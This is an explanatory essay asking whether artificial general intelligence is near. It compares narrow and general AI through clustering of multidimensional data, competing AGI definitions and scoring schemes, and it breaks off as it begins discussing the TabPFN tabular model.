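# Is artificial general intelligence near? Narrow and general AI compared by how they understand multidimensional data

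## The claim about data, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Narrow AI works only on the tasks or kinds of data it was built or trained for, such as playing chess or looking for tumours in scans. Researchers disagree about exactly where the boundary between the two lies, whether any system of 2026 is AGI, and, if none is, how long it will take to develop one.

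One argument that AGI is not near is that current systems find structure only in the kinds of data that people have prepared for them, and only under a framing that people have supplied. On this view, no system broadly understands data, which would mean taking an unfamiliar set of measurements, working out which of them matter, and finding the groups the items fall into. By this standard, a system that cannot do this is narrow, no matter how many tasks it performs.

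Parts of this argument appear in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) by the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss. He wrote that an AGI would have to cope with data that is noisy, unreliable, incomplete and multi-dimensional, with many features arriving at once. There is also far too much of it, so the system needs some control over which data it takes in and in how much detail. Developers had traditionally dealt with the excess by selecting and formatting the data beforehand, but Voss thought they overlooked that the extra intelligence then "resides in the human, not the software". He also considered forming concepts unaided one of the key tests of intelligence, and held that systems with human-defined concepts fail it. He was not sceptical about AGI, though, and thought the hardware of 2002 was good enough to build one. He was writing long before today's language models, which are neural networks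 trained to predict text.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, the data scientist Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues that current models succeed because people have already done the hard part, which is turning a messy problem into a well-structured one. He calls this reliance on people an "anthropogenic debt". A well-structured problem has a definite test for a solution and known sets of possible states and moves between them. Chess has all of these from the start, but climate policy has none, and much of the work there is deciding what the problem is. Roitblat lists seventeen things that people contribute when a generative model solves a problem, including the training data, the number of layers and the prompt. He lists only one contribution from the machine, which is adjusting parameters during training. One of his examples is a medical study that compared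 physicians with a language model working alone. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, so in his view they had measured the quality of the prompt as much as that of the model.

The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Many of its items concern how people built the model, but humans also depend on brain wiring they didn't choose and a language they didn't invent. The items that bear on generality are those a person must supply for each new problem: choosing the problem, framing it, writing the prompt, and defining success. This objection doesn't apply to Roitblat's second point, that a correct answer does not reveal the method behind it. A model can pass the same test with a general method or with one that works only on that test.

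Voss states a requirement and Roitblat describes a dependence on people, but neither claims that a failure to understand clusters is what keeps AI narrow. Checking that further claim requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Features, clusters and k-means

A feature is one measured property of an item, such as a person's age or income, and each feature is one dimension of the data. An item with two features can be plotted as a point on graph paper, and an item with three as a point in a room. The same arithmetic works for a thousand features, although nobody can picture the space. A cluster is a group of items more similar to one another than to the rest, under a chosen measure of similarity. Clustering means finding such groups in unlabeled data.

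The best-known method is k-means. The user picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm then works in a loop:

1. It places k centres, often on k randomly picked items.
2. It assigns every item to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of the items assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no item changes group.

Each pass lowers the sum of the squared distances between the items and their centres, or leaves it unchanged. A smaller total means tighter groups.

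For example, four people might have the following ages in years and incomes in thousands of dollars: A (20, 30), B (22, 50), C (60, 31) and D (62, 51). With k = 2, a split by age puts A and B in one group and C and D in the other. The centre of A and B is (21, 40). A is 1 year and 10 thousand dollars from it, so its squared distance is 1² + 10² = 101. B's squared distance is the same, as are those of C and D from their own centre at (61, 41), so the total is 4 × 101 = 404. The split by income, with A and C in one group and B and D in the other, has a total of 1,601. The age split has the lowest total of the seven ways to divide four people into two groups.

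If we write the incomes in single dollars, A becomes (20, 30,000). The people are the same, but every gap in income is a thousand times larger and its square a million times larger. Age therefore has almost no effect on the comparison, and the split by income is better by a wide margin.

| Groups | Income in thousands | Income in single dollars | Both features standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, D (by age) | 404 | 400,000,004 | 4 |
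| A, C and B, D (by income) | 1,601 | 1,001,600 | 4 |
| A, D and B, C | 2,005 | 401,001,604 | 8 |

A statistician would object to mixing raw years with raw dollars. The usual remedy is to standardise, dividing each feature by its standard deviation (a measure of its spread) so that both count equally. Giving the features equal weight is itself a decision about what matters, and for these four people it produces an exact tie, as the last column shows.

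The number of clusters raises the same difficulty. With incomes in thousands, the best achievable total falls from 2,005 with one group to 404 with two, 202 with three and 0 with four, when each person is a group of one. Adding groups never raises the best total, so the total can't be used to choose how many groups to have. The computer scientists Ackerman and Ben-David make a more general point in *Measures of Clustering Quality*. They say that common scores of this kind inherently favor either finer or coarser groupings, and that anyone who uses them has to fix the number of clusters first.

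K-means can also settle on a poor grouping because of where its centres start. If the first two centres are at A and B, then C joins A, D joins B, and the centres move to (40, 30.5) and (42, 50.5). No point changes group after that, so the algorithm stops at a total of 1,601, about four times the best total. Users get round this by running it from many starting positions and keeping the best result. More computing power therefore helps with a bad start, but it doesn't help users choose between measuring in thousands of dollars and in single dollars.

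### What changes in many dimensions

Real tables can have hundreds or thousands of features, and distance behaves oddly with that many. If every feature varies independently and follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then the difference between two random items on any one feature has a variance of 2. The squared distance over n features therefore averages 2n, and the distance is about √(2n). The standard deviation of that distance stays close to 1 however large n becomes.

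With n = 2, the average distance is about 1.8 and the spread is about 0.9, so some neighbours are much nearer than others. With n = 1,000, the average distance is 44.7, but the spread is still about 1. A pair of items closer than average by four times the spread, which occurs roughly once in 30,000 pairs, is only 9% closer than a typical pair. Nearly all distances are therefore similar, and a method that assigns each item to the nearest centre has to rely on small differences.

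The mathematicians Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, regard this as one side of a coin. The near-equality of distances makes similarity search difficult or even useless, they write, but it also makes the geometry of the data simpler, and some tasks become easier as a result. Separating one point from all the others is their main case. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can cut off a single point only if that point sits at a corner of the scatter's outer edge. In high dimensions nearly every random point sits at such a corner. For M points drawn evenly from a ball in n dimensions, the chance that a flat boundary cuts one of them off from the rest is at least

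1 − rⁿ − ½(M − 1)(1 − r²)^(n/2)

for any r between 0 and 1. With 100 dimensions, a billion points and r = 0.9, this lower bound is above 0.9999.

Gorban and Tyukin describe correcting a neural network that detects pedestrians in images. Each decision the network makes yields a list of 2,000 numbers. One linear rule on those numbers removed several false alarms without damaging the network's other decisions, although performance began to deteriorate as the number of errors to remove grew. Their results cover particular well-behaved distributions, such as bell curves, distributions in balls and ellipsoids, and certain distributions in a cube. They say the results can be generalised to others, for example to features that depend weakly on one another.

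They also repeat an older fact that bears more on what counts as understanding. In n dimensions, a flat boundary can separate n + 1 points into any two classes, as long as the points have no accidental alignments. If we describe 1,001 people by 1,000 features each and label every person by a coin toss, some flat boundary will separate heads from tails perfectly, but it will predict the next person's label no better than another coin toss. So the mere existence of a rule that separates two groups in high-dimensional data is very weak evidence that a system has understood a difference between them.

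The distances worked out above assume that the features vary independently, but real features are often strongly related. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of robins in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*. Heavier robins are also bulkier, so in a plot of mass against volume the birds fall close to a line, and they differ in little more than one direction even though the plot has two features. In an extreme case, a table's 1,000 features might be 200 copies each of five independent measurements. The spread of the distances would then be about a third of the average distance, as it is in five dimensions, instead of about 2%. The number of columns in a table is therefore a poor guide to how hard its structure is to find, though a person or program still has to identify which columns repeat one another.

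### Why no single rule can suit all data

It is tempting to think that a cleverer algorithm could make these decisions disappear. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, put a limit on that hope. He considered any rule that takes the distances between items and returns one division of the items into groups, and he proposed three modest-looking properties for it:

- Scale-invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
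- Richness: for every possible grouping, there is some set of distances for which the rule returns it.
- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move farther apart, the rule still returns the same groups.

No rule has all three properties. If one did, then by richness there would be distances P for which it puts all the items in one group, and distances Q for which it leaves every item on its own. We can shrink Q by a common factor until its largest distance is smaller than the smallest distance in P. By scale-invariance, the rule must still leave every item on its own. But the shrunken Q is also P with every distance reduced, and under P all the items share a group, so by consistency the rule must put them all together, which is a contradiction.

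Ackerman and Ben-David argued in 2008 that the theorem does not show that clustering lacks a coherent definition, though people often read it that way. They attribute the result to how Kleinberg framed the question, particularly the consistency property. In their example, the data starts as six good clusters. Consistency permits tightening each cluster and moving the clusters apart unevenly, which can leave them in three obvious pairs. The six groups are no worse than before, but three groups now describe the data better, and consistency forbids the rule to switch. Ackerman and Ben-David therefore replace the rule that returns one grouping with a score for the quality of any proposed grouping, and require only that tightening and separating the groups never worsen the score. All three properties can then hold together. One score that satisfies them is the average, over all items, of the ratio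 between an item's distance to its nearest cluster centre and its distance to the second nearest.

Kleinberg had doubts about consistency too, according to *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024), which also describes another way to avoid the theorem. If the number of clusters is fixed in advance, some rules satisfy scale-invariance, consistency exactly as Kleinberg defined it, and a version of richness limited to groupings with that number of clusters. But a person must then choose the number, which is one of the decisions an automatic rule was supposed to remove.

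The newest way around Kleinberg's theorem, in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026), is to let the method return a hierarchy, with clusters nested inside larger clusters, as species nest inside families. If tightening a cluster brings out two sub-clusters within it, a hierarchy can keep the old cluster and add the new ones. Close analogues of Kleinberg's three properties are then compatible. Kuroda and colleagues prove that uncountably many methods satisfy them and that no one method contains all the detail the others find. Several textbook methods don't qualify. All the qualifying methods find the clusters that stand far enough apart from everything else, so the choice of method matters much less where the groups are obvious.

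These escapes do not help much with the four people. All of these results start from distances that somebody has already computed. Scale-invariance concerns multiplying all the distances by one number, whereas switching from thousands of dollars to single dollars stretches income and leaves age alone. The three properties allow a method to give different answers before and after that switch. A hierarchy does not help either, because its clusters must nest or stay apart. The group of A and B overlaps with the group of A and C without either containing the other, so no single hierarchy can hold both the age split and the income split.

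"Broad understanding" of data therefore cannot mean having one clustering rule that is right for all data, and people don't have such a rule either. In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Christian Hennig (2015) argues that the "true" clusters depend on the context and on the purpose of the grouping. Biologists cluster organisms to mark off species, physicians cluster patients to classify diseases, and companies cluster customers to sell them things, and each group has different reasons for putting two items together. A species can be spread over a huge area and vary greatly in size, so k-means is a bad choice for biologists because it penalises large distances within a group. A real category also may not form a visible cluster. Men and women differ, for example, but may answer an attitude survey in much the same way. Hennig argues that even researchers who want to discover real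 structure should not hope that the data alone will reveal it, because they have to decide what would count as real, and that takes knowledge of the subject.

On this account, understanding a dataset is closer to judgement than to calculation, because it means knowing the purpose of the grouping and choosing features and a method that suit it.

### Everyday categories as clusters

Ordinary concepts arguably work in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines a space, which he calls "thingspace", with a dimension for every property a thing can have. Each robin is a point in this space. Robins form a tight cluster, with sparrows and pigeons in other clusters close by, eagles and falcons a little farther off, and penguins and ostriches at the outskirts. The word "bird" refers to this whole region and needs no exact definition. The phrase "feathered flying things" works well enough, although penguins do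 not fly, because it leads a listener to the right part of the space. In his view, the category follows from structure that already exists in the world.

If this is right, finding clusters is a large part of having concepts, and a system that could not do it unaided would lack something fundamental. Voss similarly describes concepts as ranges of values along many feature dimensions, with fuzzy edges that shift with the context.

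The objection is that the clusters depend on which features are used. Dolphins belong with fish if we compare body shape and habitat, but with mammals if we compare lungs, milk and ancestry. Neither grouping is a mistake, and a fisherman might have good reason to use the first and a geneticist the second. Yudkowsky's picture has the same dependence, since he asks for a measure of distance that matches human perceptions of similarity as closely as possible. Human judgment therefore shapes the map before any birds are placed on it.

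A defender of the picture can answer that the world still constrains the choice of features. Robins resemble one another in shape, song, diet, DNA and many other ways, so almost any reasonable selection of features will group them together. A category whose members share only one feature, such as people whose surname has six letters, is useless for predicting anything else. This seems correct, and it fits Kuroda and colleagues' finding that their methods agreed on a core of well-separated clusters. But in harder cases, such as dolphins and the four people, sensible selections of features produce different groupings, and the right selection depends on a purpose that is not in the data.

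### Three tests of understanding data

"Understanding data" thus covers several abilities, and a system can have one of them without the others. Three tests keep them apart.

A neural network converts each item into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer. It passes the separation test if items from different groups lie apart in those internal numbers. Researchers commonly check this by fitting a simple rule that sorts some of the items into groups by their internal numbers, then trying the rule on items they held back. The held-back items are essential because, as with the coin tosses described above, some rule will fit any set of labels if there are enough dimensions.

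A system passes the statement test if it correctly reports which items belong together. One common score, the Rand index, is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree. Four people make six pairs, and the age split and the income split agree on only two of them, since both keep A apart from D and B apart from C. Such a score needs a reference grouping, which may be questionable. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) used 30 datasets that came with a supposedly true classification, and warns that such classes are not guaranteed to match any pattern in the data. A grouping that departs from the official one might even be more interesting scientifically. Low scores are therefore harder to interpret on real data than on artificial data, where the experimenter made the groups.

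A system passes the choice test if it chooses the features, the measure of similarity and the number of groups without human help. A person may still supply the purpose, because without one there is no right answer and a failure would mean little. For example, the age split is better if the purpose is to group the four people by how soon they will need a pension, and the income split is better if the purpose is to group them by what they can afford to spend. Neither purpose tells the system which scales or what value of k to use.

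k-means shows how far apart the tests can come. With incomes in thousands, k = 2 and a good starting position, it reports exactly the right groups for the pension question, and so passes the statement test. It also fails the choice test completely, because every decision that made the answer right came from the person who set it up.

The argument that AI remains narrow depends most on the choice test, because that test covers both Voss's concern about selecting data and Roitblat's about framing problems. A system that repeatedly passed all three tests on kinds of data nobody had prepared for it would refute the argument. Isolated failures would not establish it, because the comparison is with people, who are also unreliable at this. Hennig reviews experiments in which volunteers grouped dots on a page without being told what the dots meant. They tended to look for dense patches and for shapes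 of a similar kind, but their groupings varied considerably from person to person.

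## Proposed definitions of narrow and general AI

Researchers distinguish narrow from general AI in quite different ways, so whether failing the choice test would make a system narrow depends on the definition.

Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin set out the contrast in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a collection they edited that also contains Voss's essay. They use "narrow AI" for systems that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving a car. A general system can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, has some understanding and control of itself, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when its developers created it. The last condition matters most, because without it a developer could make a "general" system by combining a chess program, a diagnosis program and a few hundred others,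 with a switch to choose between them.

This contrast does not refer to people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a later article in which Goertzel calls AGI an abstract notion that is not inherently tied to human characteristics. He thought researchers usually aim at the human level because a concrete target makes systems easier to evaluate and compare.

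Other early uses of the term did refer to people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, trace it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. In 2001 Goertzel and the AI researcher Shane Legg popularised the term among computer scientists, using it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. As Morris and colleagues point out, this definition does not specify which tasks or which people. It also does not specify whether the machine must already have the abilities or only be able to acquire them. In 2015 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan chose the second option, describing AGI as AI that can learn to perform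 as broad a range of tasks as a human.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence without reference to humans, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then express this definition mathematically.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Nobody tells the agent the goal, so it has to work it out from the rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and receives a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased enough to make another guess better, an agent that keeps count will eventually switch to it.

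The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and produces the next action.
- μ is one environment, including its way of giving rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
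- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, a quantity known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment about one in a million. A perfect result in the 20-bit environment therefore adds only about as much to the sum as a gain of 0.001 in the 10-bit one.

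The weights are meant to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, a preference known as Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter note that intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58 for k = 5. Both answers fit the series, and we prefer 10 only because the rule behind it is simpler.

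Nobody can calculate Υ, because it depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The obvious way to find that program is to run all the shorter ones and check what they produce, but some of them never stop, and no general procedure can tell which ones. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists as one of the definition's two major limitations. Any program that describes μ gives an upper limit on K(μ), so approximations are possible. Even so, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original as a theoretical definition that is not suited to evaluating real agents directly.

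Another difficulty, similar to the choice between dollars and thousands of dollars, is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for any reasonable language. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of just ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. This could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

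Because universal intelligence weights simple environments most heavily, it can rank a specialised system below a very crude general learner. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They compare it with a learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten this learner repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it has higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments and Deep Blue can't.

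The same weighting makes the formula an odd measure of usefulness. A hospital or a stock market would need a very long description, so competence in either adds almost nothing to the sum. People who can run a hospital can also pick up simple regularities, and Legg and Hutter could answer that any agent able to run one would too. But Deep Blue shows that an agent can be skilled in a complicated environment without any skill in easier ones.

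The formula ranks agents but doesn't classify them as narrow or general. As in the choice test, the agent is given a purpose, here through the environment's rewards, and must work out for itself which parts of its observations matter.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, wanted something that people could apply to real systems. They separate two properties that other definitions run together. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A system is narrow if it handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks. It is general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Within each of these two columns it receives a level:

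- Level 0, No AI: for example, calculator software.
- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human.

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system has to meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them Level 1 general systems, or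 "Emerging AGI". No public system had then reached Competent AGI, which Morris and colleagues think best fits many earlier conceptions of AGI.

Two of their principles are relevant to the argument about data. First, they judge a system's capabilities and ignore its processes, so it need not think or understand as a human does. Roitblat's observation that a correct answer does not reveal the method behind it does not undermine such a definition if the tests are varied enough to expose a method that works on only one of them. Second, they treat the ability to learn new tasks, and to know when to ask a person for help, as a prerequisite for generality. A system that needed people to frame every new problem would have trouble meeting this condition, however well it scored on familiar ones.

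The grid divides performance into fine grades but barely distinguishes degrees of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to treating generality as a property that a system either has or lacks, and based their levels on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are.

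The meaning of "most" also depends on how the tasks are counted. Suppose that a system reaches the 50th percentile on only 40 of 100 tasks, so it is not Competent AGI, and that 30 of its 60 failures are different kinds of visual puzzle. If the tester counts those puzzles as one task, the system passes 40 of 71 tasks and moves up a level without any change in what it can do. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that unambiguous classification will require a standard set of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the company whose researchers designed the grid.

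### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft clause

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the labour market determines which tasks count. The standard is also high. Morris and colleagues think it best matches their Level 4, two levels above the one that fits Legg's and Shanahan's descriptions. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI, because one compares it with the median skilled adult and the other with the top one per cent.

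Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on results but object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear market value. They also object that even a capable system produces no economic value until somebody deploys it, which laws or public opinion might prevent. It is also unclear whether physical labour counts, though they suspect that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

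For several years, money depended on this definition or something like it. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) describes a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest partner, under which Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared it had achieved AGI. The two companies had already weakened the clause in October 2025, when Microsoft secured its rights to the technology until 2032.

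On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, and Microsoft posted the same statement, which does not mention AGI. The agreement gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls that phrase an apparent reference to the AGI clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* and Exame both report that the clause is gone, and Exame adds that there is no longer an independent panel to declare that AGI has arrived. Only the press reports state that the clause was removed, though the official wording fits them well.

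The companies replaced an unidentifiable event with two calendar dates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived.

### The AGI score

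In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure progress towards it as a percentage, with 100% meaning AGI. They reject economic value as a measure because narrow technologies can produce a great deal of it. The iPhone, for example, has earned billions but is not generally intelligent.

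Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed over decades from the results of many different tests. They mainly used factor analysis, which finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together, and took each group as a sign of an underlying ability. This is a search for structure in multidimensional data, in which each person is an item and each test score is a feature. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each ten points.

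| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

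GPT-5 scored lowest on long-term memory storage, where it got zero. This is the ability to retain new information from recent experience, and the tests include recalling the name of a person met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Its next-lowest score was for speed, partly because it processes images and sound slowly. On retrieval, GPT-5 got four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the four for avoiding made-up facts.

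Users can work around the missing memory by putting old conversations or whole collections of documents into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength hides a weakness, and they argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Under the principle of Morris and colleagues, a system that remembers by rereading its notes has as good a claim to being general AI as one that changes its own weights, if it does the task equally well. The disagreement is partly factual, since it depends on how well a system can do long tasks by rereading notes.

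The equal weights are harder to defend, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe them as one of many possible choices. Different weights can change the total substantially. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total, and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 68%. If long-term memory storage alone made up 30%, GPT-5 would score 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. A score based on that idea might multiply the ten results instead of adding them, which would give GPT-5 zero. They warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

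The weights in the AGI score matter especially for the argument about data, because the ability closest to choosing features without help is worth only one point out of a hundred. This ability, which the reasoning tests call adaptation, is inferring unstated classification rules from feedback. The standard example is a card-sorting test in which nobody tells the participant whether to sort by colour, shape or number. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation. Induction, the broader ability to discover the principle behind a phenomenon, is worth four points, and GPT-5 got two.

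The list of abilities is also open to doubt because it relies on factor analysis of human test scores. That analysis shows which skills go together in people, but the same skills may not go together in machines. The table suggests that they don't, since it shows full marks in mathematics alongside no memory of the day before, a combination that is rare in people. A test that is a good sign of a wider ability in people may therefore show very little about a language model.

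The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model from the summer of 2025. They do not tie the score to a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, though different graders may reach different totals.

### Objections to a single scale

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we cannot imagine the problems we are unable to solve.

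Simple counting supports him. Items with 60 yes-or-no features can take 2⁶⁰ forms, about a billion billion. A rule for sorting them into two classes has to assign each form to a class, so writing down a typical rule would take 2⁶⁰ bits, or roughly 144,000 terabytes, which is more than any person could learn. Brains and computers can therefore learn only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible ways to classify data with even a modest number of dimensions.

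But nearly all of those rules are as patternless as the coin-toss labels in the example of the 1,001 people, so being unable to learn them is hardly a defect. Legg and Hutter's definition gives them almost no weight for the same reason. LeCun's point rules out a "general" intelligence that can do everything, but not one as broad as a person's, which is what most of the definitions require. That standard is a human one, though, and the word "general" overstates its breadth.

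The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize the habit of ranking minds on one line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They understand intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can be good at one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at another. Ranking all systems on one line requires dividing cognition into types of task, giving each type a weight and combining the results. They argue that for any model that does this, another model about as plausible will give a very different answer. They do not mention the AGI score, but its range from 44% to 68% for GPT-5 illustrates their point. Legg and Hutter's sum also looks vulnerable because it depends on the programming language.

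They also think it is hard to justify using humans as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. Humans are helpless in the deep sea and cannot detect electric fields in water, but it would be unfair to judge our intelligence by a dolphin's standards. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others in combinations we don't see in people.

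This argument doesn't apply when one system does at least as well as another on every ability, because no weighting could then reverse their order. In the table above, GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so the progress between them is much more certain than the figure of 57%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their objection is strongest when each side is better than the other at some things, as with GPT-5 and a well-educated adult.

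It also affects what a failure with data can prove. Critics of image classifiers often cite pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the software mislabels them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer with a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the classifiers respond consistently to features that are really in the images but that people cannot see. A system that groups data oddly may therefore have used different features from the ones we use, much as a geneticist and a fisherman classify dolphins differently. One bizarre mistake shows a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. This argument does not apply to a system that repeatedly fails to group unfamiliar data, whatever the kind of data, even when the purpose is clearly stated.

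### A chess program and GPT-5 under each definition

| Definition | Deep Blue | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Narrow | General only if temporary learning counts |
| Legg and Hutter | Very low, below a crude learner | Probably higher, but nobody can compute it |
| Morris and colleagues | Level 4, narrow | General; Level 1 or 2, depending on the tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | Not AGI |
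| Hendrycks and colleagues | About 0% | 57%, so not AGI |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Narrow by almost any measure | No single verdict |

Some of these verdicts are inferences, since most of the definitions are older than GPT-5 and Hendrycks and colleagues did not test Deep Blue. Deep Blue would score about 0% on their test because it could not read the questions. Its Level 4 rating appears in the version of the grid reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). A modern chess engine that beats every human would meet the standard for Level 5, but it would still be narrow because getting better at chess does not move a system into the general column.

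The definitions agree on how to classify Deep Blue but not GPT-5. Under Goertzel and Pennachin's contrast, the classification depends on what counts as learning. GPT-5 can pick up a new task from instructions and examples in its input (in-context learning), but its weights do not change and it keeps nothing afterwards unless someone supplies the material again. Under the grid, the classification depends on which tasks are tested. GPT-5 earned more than half marks on five of the ten abilities in the AGI score and less than half on the other five. Half marks are not the same as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but with so even a split, the result could easily depend on how the tester counts. GPT-5 most clearly falls short of OpenAI's definition, because a system that retains nothing from one week to the next could hardly outperform people at most paid work.

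The definitions also differ on how much it would matter if a system could understand data only when people framed it first. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system that could not infer unstated classification rules would score below 100% and so would not be AGI, but it might score 99%. Under OpenAI's charter, the importance of this limitation depends on how much paid work involves deciding what to measure and how to group it. In the grid, such a system could fail every task of this kind and still be competent at most tasks, unless it failed because of a wider inability to learn new skills. Only the definitions by Goertzel and Pennachin and by Legg and Hutter define "general" almost entirely as coping with problems that nobody has prepared. The argument that AI remains narrow because people frame its data is therefore strongest under these two definitions, the oldest in the table,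 and needs additional premises under the others.

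## TabPFN: one model for many kinds of table

Much scientific and business data comes in tables, where each row is an item and each column is a feature. The usual task is to predict one column, such as whether a patient has a disease, from the others. For about twenty years, gradient-boosted decision trees were the strongest method. A decision tree sorts items with a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM are well-known programs that work this way.

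With these programs, someone has to train a new model for every table and tune its settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, by trying many combinations and keeping the one that best predicts held-back rows. The resulting model is narrow. One that predicts heart disease is useless for predicting loan defaults because the columns in the two tables mean different things.

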